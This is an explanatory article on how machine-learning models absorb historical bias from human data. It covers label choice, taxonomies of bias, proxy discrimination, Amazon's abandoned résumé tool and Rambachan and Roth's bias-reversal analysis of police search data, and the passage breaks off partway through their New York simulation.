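# How algorithms absorb historical bias from human data, and why they favour behaviour that is easy to count

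## What does it mean for data to carry historical bias?

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, employers to filter résumés, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and websites to choose which posts and search results a visitor sees. The examples record what people earned, clicked on or wrote, and how banks, employers and police officers treated them. If that treatment was unequal, the examples contain the inequality, and a program that fits them closely can carry it into new decisions. Researchers call this historical bias.

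### How a model learns

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022) that institutions turn populations into tables, with a row for each person and a column for each measurement. The six loan applications below are invented, but a lender's real file has the same form.

| Applicant | Yearly income | Debt payments as a share of income | Loan officer's decision | Repaid? |
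|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $62,000 | 10% | approved | yes |
| B | $48,000 | 20% | approved | yes |
| C | $55,000 | 45% | approved | no |
| D | $39,000 | 30% | approved | yes |
| E | $41,000 | 50% | approved | no |
| F | $35,000 | 25% | refused | unknown |

Income and debt share are features, the recorded facts that a model uses as input. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Suppose the lender picks the last column as the label. Only five rows are then usable, because nobody knows whether F would have repaid. Suppose also that the model may use only one kind of rule, which predicts repayment if the debt share is below some cut-off.

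Training needs a measure of error, which here can be the number of rows the rule gets wrong. With a cut-off of 15%, the rule predicts repayment for A alone and is wrong about B and D. At 25% it is wrong only about D. At 40% it makes no mistakes, and training stops. The trained model then predicts repayment for a new applicant with a debt share of 35%.

Commercial models weigh many features and usually produce a score between 0 and 1, which the lender converts into a decision, but the principle is the same. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes training as finding the function *f* that minimises the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is a row's features, *y* is its label, and *J* is the penalty for a wrong prediction.

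Developers also hold back some rows of data to test the model. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a loan file on 1,000 people, with 600 used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test. The test rows normally come from the same file as the training rows, so a good test score shows that the model has captured the patterns in the file, but not that those patterns are fair.

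If the lender instead uses the officer's decision as the label, all six rows are usable, and the rule "approve if income is above $37,000" reproduces every decision. F gets no loan under this rule, but would have got one under the rule trained on repayment, because F's debt share of 25% is well below 40%. Both models fit their training labels perfectly, and they disagree about F because the lender chose a different column as the label for each.

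### From an event to a label

That choice of column is the last in a series of choices, which a single missed payment can illustrate. Suppose a warehouse manager has to cut somebody's shifts, and the worker who loses them misses that month's payment on a car loan. The lender notices because it keeps accounts. If the worker had borrowed the money from a brother, the brother might have excused the missed payment, and nobody would have recorded it.

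Next, somebody has to pass the information on. In the United States, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023), tens of thousands of firms voluntarily share their customers' borrowing and repayment histories each month, mainly with Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and the resulting files cover about nine in ten American adults. Credit bureaus in some countries and periods have stored only failures to pay, while others have also stored punctual payments. So the worker's two years of paying on time may or may not appear beside the one bad month, and in many places public rules determine how long the bad month stays on file.

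Finally, someone building a model decides which recorded fact to predict. Equifax's *Product Overview* for the FICO Risk Score, a credit score, defines the outcome as falling more than 90 days behind within the next 24 months. Under that definition, a worker who catches up after 80 days is in the same group as people who never missed a payment, while one who catches up after 100 days is in the same group as people who stopped paying altogether. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) mentions a different label for the same purpose, the probability of missing a payment, under which the worker who was 80 days late would count as a failure.

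No one can observe creditworthiness directly, so both labels serve as proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of the one that matters. Barocas and colleagues go further and argue that creditworthiness is an idea lenders made up for the purpose of lending, not a property that people have or lack. If so, there is no true value to check the proxy against, and choosing between 90 days and one missed payment partly decides what "creditworthiness" means.

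In practice, the available data often determines what a model is built to predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a company whose subsidiary sold leads to car dealers. The leads were details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. Managers wanted to improve the leads' "quality", which they first took to mean the chance that a particular dealer would finance a particular person. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead. The accepted view in the business was that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the team trained models to predict whether a person's score was above 500. Many scores were available only as ranges, and one common range, 476 to 525, included scores on both sides of the threshold. The models did little better than chance within that range,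 and the company eventually halted the project.

Matching people to dealers would have given most of them some chance of an offer, whereas the 500 line would have cut off everyone below it, including people like those dealers had sometimes financed before. Passi and Barocas decline to call matching fairer, because it would also have copied whatever prejudices the dealers already had. They found that the staff chose between the two labels based on cost, business needs and the available data, and never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

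This was one company, but interviews elsewhere point the same way. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen their labels. One had planned to use a heart condition as the label for diabetes complications, found it hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to features already in the dataset. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive accuracy but were more willing to compromise on validity, meaning how well the label captured the intended concept. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that how easy a label is to predict can influence whether people choose it.

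### Data that people produce and data that institutions collect

Credit files and arrest records are examples of collected data, which institutions record about people. Police officers decide whom to stop and arrest, and developers of risk scores for the courts then use arrests as a proxy for crime, because nobody has a full record of who committed crimes.

User-generated data is data that people produce themselves. It includes the news articles and web pages from which language software learns how words go together, and the clicks on search results that search engines treat as a sign of relevance. In the survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) name both sources and argue that human biases enter through each.

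Bias enters arrest records and web text in different ways, though. A police department can distort arrest records by patrolling one district more heavily than another, and the people who live there have no say in that decision. Web text comes from thousands of writers who each put down what seems normal to them, so the word "nurse" ends up near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. An institution also shapes web data, since a company decides which pages to gather and which clicks to log.

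### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because statisticians, programmers and lawyers use it for different things.

In machine learning, inductive bias means the assumptions built into a learning method, such as a preference for the simplest rule that fits. In the loan table, it was the restriction to a single cut-off on debt share. There is nothing wrong with this kind of bias, and every learner needs it. A program with no assumptions could memorise five rows but would have no grounds for predicting anything about a new applicant.

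An estimate is statistically biased when its average differs from the true value. Barocas and colleagues imagine that Amazon's predicted delivery times were always a few hours too early. This would annoy customers, but a routine correction would fix it.

The third meaning is unfair treatment of a person or group. For example, a 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that the eligible areas in many American cities covered white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency and that race had played no explicit part. That may well be true, and its cost estimates may have been accurate, but people objected because the pattern followed a long history of segregation. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured postal codes ending in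 an odd digit.

A model can be free of statistical bias and still be unfair, and checking its predictions against the data will not reveal the unfairness. Finding it requires knowing which groups matter and why. The law partly answers this by defining protected groups, which are sets of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, ethnic origin or religion, on the basis of which it forbids discrimination. EU law covers only specific characteristics, and as Ntoutsi and colleagues note, a person who complains must first produce evidence of worse treatment on one of those grounds, which is often difficult.

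### When accurate data is the problem

Historical bias belongs to the third meaning. Suresh and Guttag define it as the bias that arises when data is perfectly measured and sampled, but the world as it is or was still leads to a model with harmful results. The definition deliberately excludes faulty records, such as arrest data that overstates crime in heavily patrolled districts. Better measurement could in principle correct those records, but it can't remove historical bias because the data is already accurate.

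Even if every figure in the table is correct, applicant F's income could be low because local employers long kept people of F's ethnic group out of better-paid jobs. The income rule would then reject F because of an accurate figure. An auditor checking the file line by line would find no mistakes, and adding another thousand correct rows from the same town would only strengthen the pattern.

Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. If one in twenty pictures showed a woman, the results would be accurate, but they would also lead users to think that the job belongs to men. Google changed its results to show a higher share of women. Suresh and Guttag do not claim that the data could have settled whether the results should match the real proportion, and they think the people affected should help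 decide.

One could reasonably object to calling any of this bias. If low income makes default more likely, a lender who ignores it will make more bad loans, and some of the borrowers will end up worse off. The lender did not cause the inequality and cannot repair it alone. Historical bias is therefore harder to deal with than a faulty record, because the same inequality that makes the prediction unjust may also make it useful. Calling the result bias is a moral judgement about the world that produced the data, so people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about it.

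The loan and the image search also do different kinds of harm. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, explained the difference in a 2017 keynote reported by Gizmodo. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, such as a mortgage. A representational harm occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, even if no one loses a job or a loan. According to Suresh and Guttag, allocative harm gets most of the attention because it can be measured and more people recognise it as harm. For example, a refused loan is recorded in a file, but the conclusion a girl draws from seeing a page of male executives is not.

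Two claims need testing. The first is that data from past human conduct reproduces inequality. Ntoutsi and colleagues state this in its strongest form, writing that any biases people have will enter the systems built on their data, and that systems such as the Web then amplify them. The second, from the same survey, is that algorithms favour human behaviour that is easy to quantify over behaviour that is "hard or even impossible to measure".

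## How do the surveys classify the ways bias enters data?

Both claims come from a survey with 23 authors, including computer scientists, social scientists, legal scholars and two employees of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Ntoutsi and colleagues sorted the field's research by purpose. Research on understanding bias covers how prejudice arises in society, gets into data and can be defined formally. Research on mitigating bias covers changes to the training data, the learning method or the finished model. Research on accounting for bias covers precautions during data collection and ways to explain a system's decisions afterwards. Ntoutsi and colleagues also discuss the law, mainly EU law, alongside each part.

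They define bias as the "inclination or prejudice of a decision made by an AI system" for or against a person or group, especially in a way people consider unfair. Their abstract instead defines bias as problems in gathering or processing data that might lead to prejudiced decisions. Historical bias fits the main text's definition but not obviously the abstract's, because it can occur without any fault in the data.

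### Society, features and samples

The survey begins with institutional bias, the tendency of an institution's procedures to favour some social groups over others. This can happen without ill will when the majority follows existing norms. Algorithms become part of the institution and may add to the bias by favouring whatever is easy to quantify. Some data is also easier to obtain, and Ntoutsi and colleagues mention that this has led researchers to overstate Twitter's role in social events. An organisation that adopts an algorithm may also start collecting data to suit it, for example through tracking and surveillance. Ntoutsi and colleagues admit that nobody fully understands how algorithms and institutions influence each other, and they support this part with citations rather than measurements.

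In this account, bias shows up in data in two ways. The first is through sensitive features, such as sex or ethnic origin, and other facts correlated with them. Deleting the sensitive column doesn't remove the bias, because other columns, such as a person's neighbourhood, can reveal the same information (researchers call this redundant encoding). In the survey's hypothetical example of car insurance, members of a minority and aggressive drivers both like red cars. A model that predicts accidents will learn that red cars crash more often, and the insurer may charge their owners more.

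Suppose there are 900 majority drivers and 100 minority drivers, and 10% of each group drive aggressively. All the aggressive drivers own red cars, as do 10% of the careful majority drivers and 50% of the careful minority drivers. Of the 226 red-car owners, 100 (44%) drive aggressively, and no owners of other cars do, so colour is a very good predictor of aggressive driving. But half of the careful minority drivers pay the higher premium for red cars, compared with a tenth of the careful majority drivers, although the two groups drive equally well.

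Red paint doesn't cause accidents, so an insurer who could record driving style directly wouldn't need the colour, and the gap between the groups in this example would disappear. Ntoutsi and colleagues therefore see causal analysis, which means finding out which facts influence which others, as a basic tool for dealing with bias.

The other way bias enters data is through unrepresentative samples. According to the survey, which cites a 2016 article by Barocas and Selbst, large datasets are often by-products of some other activity and were not designed with the care of a statistical study. People may choose whether to take part (self-selection bias), some kinds of event are more likely than others to be reported (reporting bias), and observers may be more likely to notice something in one group than in another (detection bias). Appearing too often can harm a group as much as appearing too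 rarely. For example, women are scarce in some image collections, while Black people are over-represented in drug arrests.

### Six sources and two engineers

A wrong label has no clear place in this scheme. Suresh and Guttag gave it one in 2019 by describing what can go wrong at each stage from data collection to the finished model's use. They begin with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects images of women until the two sexes are equally common, and the detector gets better on women. Her co-worker's model, trained on people's ratings of job candidates, is much less likely to predict that women are suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model's behaviour doesn't change.

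The smile detector had too few examples. Each new photograph came with a correct label, so it gave the model accurate information about women's smiles. In the other case, the ratings themselves were the problem. Suppose that raters mark every woman one point lower than an equally able man. A model trained on 50 women can only roughly estimate the penalty, but one trained on 5,000 can estimate it precisely and will reproduce it more faithfully. Random errors would cancel out as the data grew, but these errors all lower women's ratings.

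Suresh and Guttag also express this in symbols. *Y* is the quantity of interest, such as a candidate's real suitability. A process *t* turns *Y* into a recorded label, and a process *s* selects the people who enter the dataset. Collecting more data changes only *s*, so if the fault is in *t*, the new rows will have it too.

They call the smile detector's problem representation bias and the ratings' problem measurement bias. Historical bias is a separate category.

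Representation bias can occur even in a perfectly drawn sample. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a faithful sample still gives a model little information about them. Ntoutsi and colleagues use "unrepresentative sample" more narrowly, to mean a mismatch between the training data and the data the model is later used on. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, has both problems. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India.

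The other three categories concern what happens after the data has been collected:

- Aggregation bias arises when a single model covers groups for which the same fact means different things. Studies suggest that levels of HbA1c, a blood marker used to monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and sexes. One model may therefore suit none of them, even if each group contributes equally to the data.
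- Evaluation bias arises when the test data leaves people out. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a program could fail on them and still get a good score.
- Deployment bias arises when people use a model for something it was not built to do. For example, a court might use a score that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

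In their 2021 version, Suresh and Guttag added learning bias, which covers training choices that widen gaps in performance. Shrinking a model, for instance, tends to erase what it learned about rare cases while preserving what it learned about common ones. The 2021 version also replaces the smile detector with a heart-attack detector to illustrate the same point.

The engineers' models also failed in different ways. The smile detector was less accurate for women, while the hiring model's predictions depended on sex, even if they matched the ratings equally well for men and women. According to *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025), surveys often fail to separate uneven performance from predictions that depend on group membership. An auditor who compared accuracy across groups would find the smile detector's bias but might miss the hiring model's.

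### What later surveys added

Ntoutsi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research they reviewed concerns models trained on labelled examples. They say little about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards that follow its actions, and cite only one study of its fairness. They discuss generative models that produce artificial training data, and warn that an unrepresentative original dataset could make the artificial data more unfair.

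*Fairness and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, 2023) fills some of these gaps by adding generative bias, which occurs when a model's output leans too heavily on particular features or viewpoints in its training data. For example, a text generator trained mostly on Western authors may over-represent Western customs.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) adds two categories for systems that search documents and remember their users. Retrieval bias arises when a system searches documents before answering, because search rankings favour recent, well-documented material in widely used languages. Someone who asks about a benefit scheme in Santali, an Indian language, may get an answer based on an English circular, or no answer at all. Memory bias arises when an assistant stores a guess about a person, such as "likely low income",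 and treats it as fact in every later conversation. Both are plausible, but the survey illustrates them without measuring how often they happen.

Recommender systems suggest products or songs and then retrain on how users react, so their suggestions influence their future training data. Ntoutsi and colleagues mention such vicious cycles but do not classify them. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) places Suresh and Guttag's list beside Chen and colleagues' list for recommenders, which includes exposure bias and popularity bias. Its own classification keeps only historical, representation, measurement and evaluation bias, as the categories most relevant to feedback loops.

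### Where the categories agree and conflict

Barocas and Selbst also examined the stages of data mining, but from the perspective of American anti-discrimination law. In a much-cited survey, Mehrabi and colleagues grouped biases by whether they involve the data, the algorithm or the user. The three form a loop, since data trains the algorithm, the algorithm's output affects users, and users' behaviour supplies new data.

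Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, matched Suresh and Guttag's original six categories with those of Mehrabi and colleagues and a 2022 report from NIST, the US standards agency. Four of the six appear in all three works. The other two, measurement bias and aggregation bias, are missing only from the NIST report.

The table uses their comparison for Mehrabi and colleagues and for NIST. It also includes *Bias by Design* (2025), on healthcare AI, and *The Gold in Bias* (2026), on generative models.

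| What goes wrong | Suresh and Guttag's category | Who agrees | Who differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate data describes an unequal world | Historical bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST, Darapaneni and colleagues | *Bias by Design* describes an "institutional bias" that combines this with aggregation bias |
| A group has too few examples | Representation bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST, Darapaneni and colleagues | Ferrara has three overlapping names for it: sampling, representation and measurement bias |
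| A feature or label misstates the facts for some groups | Measurement bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, Darapaneni and colleagues | Ferrara and *The Gold in Bias* apply the name to lopsided samples; NIST has no match |
| One model covers groups that differ | Aggregation bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, Darapaneni and colleagues | NIST has no match |
| The test data leaves out a group | Evaluation bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST | Darapaneni and colleagues leave it out of their list |
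| People use a model for the wrong purpose | Deployment bias | Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST, Darapaneni and colleagues | |
| Past hiring judgements favoured men | Measurement bias | | Darapaneni and colleagues call it historical bias |

The term "measurement bias" causes the most practical trouble. Ferrara's example of it is a survey that gets more responses from cities than from the countryside, and one example in *The Gold in Bias* is a program that gathers web text mostly from Western news outlets and forums. Suresh and Guttag would call both representation bias. More rural responses would improve Ferrara's survey, but more rated candidates didn't improve the hiring model. An engineer who knows only that a dataset has "measurement bias" therefore can't tell whether collecting more data will help.

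"Institutional bias" also has more than one meaning. Ntoutsi and colleagues use it for a cause in society, while the definition described in *Bias by Design* includes a modelling error. *Bias by Design* finds broad agreement, however, that bias can originate in the data, in the development of the model or in its use. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the types of bias within each stage and how finely to divide them.

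Jarrahi and colleagues found even wider variation when they used software to group 6,520 research papers by topic. In some papers, bias was a number that engineers adjust inside a neural network. In others, it was a distortion in MRI scans. The search collected papers containing the word "bias", whatever it meant, so researchers who study discrimination may disagree less than this variation suggests. But the confusion goes beyond the use of one word for unrelated things. Jarrahi and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of research on social data, in which Olteanu and colleagues found it hard to separate the statistical meaning of bias from the moral one.

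### Is a model biased if it mirrors an unequal world?

The papers in the table's hiring row disagree about whether hiring data is accurate, as well as about what to call the bias. Darapaneni and colleagues' example of historical bias is a résumé-rating tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own hiring data and later abandoned. They state that the data was accurate. Suresh and Guttag treat human ratings of candidates as a source of measurement bias, which implies that such data can be inaccurate.

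Both descriptions can be correct, because whether data is accurate depends on what it is supposed to measure. Amazon's file could accurately record whom the company had hired and still be a poor record of who would have done the job well.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, express this point mathematically. They distinguish the qualities a decision should be based on (the "construct space") from the recorded facts (the "observed space"). For example, a college might care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so showing that a decision is fair requires an assumption about it.

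One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records preserve the real differences between people. If *d* is the true distance between two applicants in the relevant qualities, and *d′* is the distance between their records, then |*d* − *d′*| is never more than some small number, such as 0.01.

The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the relevant qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, so a large gap between groups in the records comes from how people were measured.

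The choice can change which applicant counts as stronger, as an invented example shows. Applicants from group A average 600 on an entrance test and applicants from group B average 550, with the same spread in each group. Paul, from group A, scored 590, and Quinn, from group B, scored 560. If what you see is what you get, Paul is the stronger applicant. If the groups are equal, the 50-point gap is an error in the test. Paul is then 10 points below his group's average and Quinn is 10 points above hers, so Quinn is stronger.

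No one can tell from the scores alone which assumption is right. Outside evidence sometimes helps. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, worked differently for African-American test takers. That casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability, but it doesn't prove that all groups are equal in every relevant quality.

They then show that the two assumptions require different rules. If the records are reliable, treating people with similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal results between groups is unfair. If the groups are really equal but the records make them look different, equal results avoid discrimination, while relying on individual records causes it. A designer therefore can't choose a fair rule without first assuming something about how well the records reflect reality.

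Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal" for cases where the test is accurate and the groups do differ. On this reading, the college should treat the groups as equal even if their achievements differ, because the difference comes from circumstances beyond the applicants' control, such as the quality of local schools. The college can then use accurate scores as they are if it wants to reward achievement at the time of admission, but not if it wants to admit people according to their potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, who traced such disagreements to different views about when in a person's life society should equalise opportunities.

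Their framework was designed for decisions about people, but much the same analysis applies to the image search for "CEO". Google raised the share of women in the results, which made them less accurate if they should depict the current heads of large companies, but was a correction if they should depict who could do the job, because the real proportion partly results from past barriers to women. Ferrara takes the second view. He says that image generators have a gender bias if they mostly show men when asked for a CEO, while noting that these results mirror women's under-representation in the real job.

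Not every difference between groups needs correcting. Ntoutsi and colleagues give the example of lung cancer, which differs between women and men in its causes, biology and survival rates. They recommend keeping the imbalance in the data and documenting the reasons for it, because evening it out could hide facts that doctors need. Suresh and Guttag similarly say that predictions ignoring group membership may make sense in hiring, where the law forbids employers to consider sex or ethnicity, but not in medicine, where those facts can help explain a patient's symptoms.

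Darapaneni and colleagues rightly warn that reweighting historical data involves a moral judgement about what the world should have been like. Leaving the data alone also involves a judgement. A college that ranks applicants by their raw scores assumes that the scores measure what it cares about, and that any unequal schooling reflected in them should count against applicants.

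## When does a model trained on past decisions inherit their discrimination?

Employers rarely know how well the people they rejected would have done the job, but they do know whom their managers hired. A developer who uses those hiring decisions as the label trains a model to imitate the managers, including any prejudice in their decisions. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) warned that imperfect data can let algorithms inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. People often shorten this warning to "bias in, bias out", which is true of only some ways of training a model on past decisions.

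### How a model can discriminate without knowing the group

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 qualified applicants for a job. Managers hired 80% of the As and 50% of the Bs. The two groups mostly live apart, with 450 As and 50 Bs in postcode 1, and 50 As and 450 Bs in postcode 2. Within each group, the managers ignored where people lived.

The firm deletes the group column and trains a model to predict hiring from the postcode. In postcode 1, managers hired 385 of 500 applicants, 360 from group A and 25 from group B, so the model gives everyone there a 0.77 probability of being hired. In postcode 2, they hired 265 of 500, 40 from group A and 225 from group B, so the model predicts 0.53. The applicants are all equally qualified, and no manager cared about postcodes. Postcodes predict hiring here only because they indicate which group a person probably belongs to.

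This is a simple case of redundant encoding. The average prediction is about 0.75 for As and 0.55 for Bs, so roughly two-thirds of the original 30-point gap remains after the deletion. The gap shrinks because postcode doesn't perfectly identify the group. The 50 Bs in postcode 1 get higher predictions because most of their neighbours are As, while the 50 As in postcode 2 get lower ones. Adding columns for schools, hobbies and previous employers would usually identify the groups more accurately and bring the gap back towards 30 points. The effect on applicants also depends on how the firm uses the score. If it interviews only people who score above 0.6, it will see 90% of the As and 10% of the Bs.

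Deleting the column would have worked if each postcode had contained 250 people from each group, because the model would then have predicted 0.65 for everyone. Real neighbourhoods are rarely that evenly mixed, and Ntoutsi and colleagues note that the link between neighbourhood and race in American cities has been used to systematically deny people bank loans.

Lenders who did this on purpose used the postcode because it stood for race. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) argue that the same thing can happen unintentionally. They reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for cases where a neutral-looking practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. A firm can meet this definition even if it knows only that the practice gives good results. The postcode model meets it, because the postcode would be useless for predicting the managers' decisions if the managers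 had treated the groups equally. The use of car colour in the insurance example doesn't, because colour predicted accidents through aggressive driving, and the minority's taste for red only made it a worse predictor.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known real case is Amazon's abandoned résumé-rating tool. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with the project. Amazon started work in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models looked for some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés, and the tool rated each candidate from one to five stars.

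By 2015 Amazon had realised that its résumé-rating tool was not treating men and women equally for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

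The rest of Dastin's account suggests why. The models gave little weight to skills common among applicants, such as writing various kinds of computer code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An engineer can delete "women's" from a list of 50,000 terms, but hundreds of the remaining terms may differ slightly in frequency between men and women, and together they can reveal a person's sex.

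The story is weaker evidence of inherited prejudice than its fame suggests. Dastin doesn't report how much lower women scored. He reports that most of the résumés came from men, but doesn't say which outcome Amazon trained the models to predict. If they predicted who would be hired, they may have copied managers' decisions. If they looked for people who resembled past applicants, the shortage of women among those applicants could have been enough to lower women's scores. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

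Other résumé models have learned to favour signs of class. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) mentions an audit which found that the two characteristics one model favoured most were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Some employers now screen résumés with language models, which also absorb associations from text on the web.

### When prejudice makes a model more lenient

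*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can favour the group those decisions were prejudiced against. In the paper's main example, police officers decide which pedestrians to search, and a model learns from the search results to predict who is carrying contraband.

Their argument requires three conditions. The first is selective labels: an outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. A search shows whether someone had contraband, but nobody learns whether the people officers let go had any, just as the lender in the earlier loan table never learned whether applicant F would have repaid. The second is what economists call taste-based discrimination. The officers act as if searching a Black person brought them an extra reward, so they search Black people on weaker grounds. The third is that the officers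 respond to cues missing from the data, such as how nervous a person seemed.

An officer searches a pedestrian when the probability of finding contraband, given everything the officer can see, is at least *c* − *τ*. The cost of a search is *c*, and *τ* is the strength of the officer's prejudice, which is zero when the pedestrian is white.

Suppose half of the Black pedestrians carry contraband with probability 0.3 and the other half with probability 0.1. Officers can tell the halves apart by their behaviour, but the file doesn't record that behaviour. With *c* = 0.2 and no prejudice, officers search only the riskier half. Contraband turns up in 30% of the searches, and a model trained on those searches predicts a risk of 0.3 for every Black pedestrian, although the true average is 0.2.

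Now let *τ* be 0.1. The threshold for Black pedestrians falls to 0.1, and officers search all of them. They find contraband in 20% of the searches, so the model predicts 0.2 for Black pedestrians. If the white pedestrians divide into the same two halves, officers still search only the riskier half, and the model still predicts 0.3 for white pedestrians. The officers' prejudice against Black people therefore leads the model to rate them as less risky than equally risky white people.

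Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and their first theorem shows that it does not depend on these particular numbers. As *τ* rises, the predicted risk for Black pedestrians with the same recorded features falls or stays the same, while the prediction for white pedestrians doesn't change. A higher *τ* lowers the threshold for searching Black pedestrians, which adds people who are less likely to carry contraband than anyone officers were already searching, so the average risk can't rise.

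The theorem compares models trained on more and less prejudiced decisions, but does not show that any of these models is fair. It also does not justify the officers' prejudice, which doubled the number of Black people they searched in this example. The theorem implies that if well-meaning officers had favoured a group by searching only its most suspicious members, a model trained on those searches would rate the whole group as riskier.

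In hiring, prejudice produces fewer records about the disadvantaged group instead of more, but it again makes the model more favourable to that group. Suppose half of the group's applicants would do the job well with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.6, and that a manager can tell them apart using information that isn't in their files. An unprejudiced manager who requires at least 0.6 hires them all, and a model trained on their performance predicts 0.7 for the group. A prejudiced manager who requires 0.75 from this group hires only the better half, and the model predicts 0.8. This prediction is more favourable but less accurate, since the true average is 0.7. In the police example, prejudice made the prediction both more favourable and more accurate, so statistical bias and favourable treatment don't always go together.

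### What the model is trained to predict

The reversal depends on training the model to predict contraband using only the people officers searched. Rambachan and Roth considered two other labels. One is whether officers searched the person, which the file records for everyone. The other is whether a search found contraband, which counts everyone officers didn't search as innocent. Their second and third theorems show that as prejudice grows, predictions for Black pedestrians rise or stay the same with either label. The table shows all three labels for the same pedestrians.

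| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Officers search only the riskier half | Officers search everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People searched | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A search | Everyone | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If the model predicts searches, the officers' prejudice goes directly into the label and doubles the prediction. If unsearched people count as innocent, prejudice removes the benefit of that assumption from the people it targets. Unprejudiced officers would leave half of this group unsearched, so contraband carried by one in ten of that half would go unrecorded. When officers search everyone in the group, those cases enter the data, and the group's predicted risk rises above the 0.15 predicted for white pedestrians with exactly the same habits.

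Developers use both labels. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers reporting that hiring algorithms often predict the human decision, and say that treating missing outcomes as zero is common in certain medical applications. Li and colleagues describe both as common in résumé screening. Predicting the recruiter's decision is attractive to a vendor because every past applicant then has a label.

Reversal can also fail when the model predicts the right outcome, if there is label bias. Officers might plant evidence on Black people or ignore what they find on white people, which Rambachan and Roth assume doesn't happen. If officers searched everyone in the example and falsely reported contraband on a quarter of the innocent people, the recorded rate would rise from 20% to 40%, and the model would predict 0.4. That is higher than the 0.3 it would have predicted if the officers had been honest and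 unprejudiced.

The omitted cues also matter, because if the file recorded the behaviour that officers react to, a model could estimate the risk separately for each half. More prejudice would then add more records from the less risky half but not change the risk of anyone with a given set of features. Rambachan and Roth found that reversal still occurs if officers make random errors in judging risk, but they caution that other kinds of discrimination, such as decisions based on false stereotypes, may lead to different conclusions.

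Removing race from the features doesn't change the model's predictions if the remaining features reveal race perfectly, so bias reversal still occurs. Redundant encoding, which carried the managers' prejudice into the postcode model, would here preserve an effect that favours the disadvantaged group. If the remaining features reveal race only in part, the effect can favour either group. For example, suppose the extra people whom prejudiced officers search come mostly from areas where white people live. Their low rate of contraband then lowers the predicted risk for those areas, which benefits white people more than Black people.

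### A simulation with New York police records

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which allowed police to stop, question and search people on the street. The public data for 2008 to 2013 covers more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that led to a search, since the outcome is unknown otherwise, and only searches of Black people and non-Hispanic white people.

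The data includes the officer's stated reason for each stop, such as carrying a suspicious object. Rambachan and Roth used this as the cue that the final models would lack. They trained a model on one part of the searches to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband from the stated reason and the other features. In the other part, they treated people whose estimated chance fell below a threshold as if officers had not searched them. To simulate prejudice, they set a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. They kept half of the searches each time, but varied the thresholds so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of those searched.

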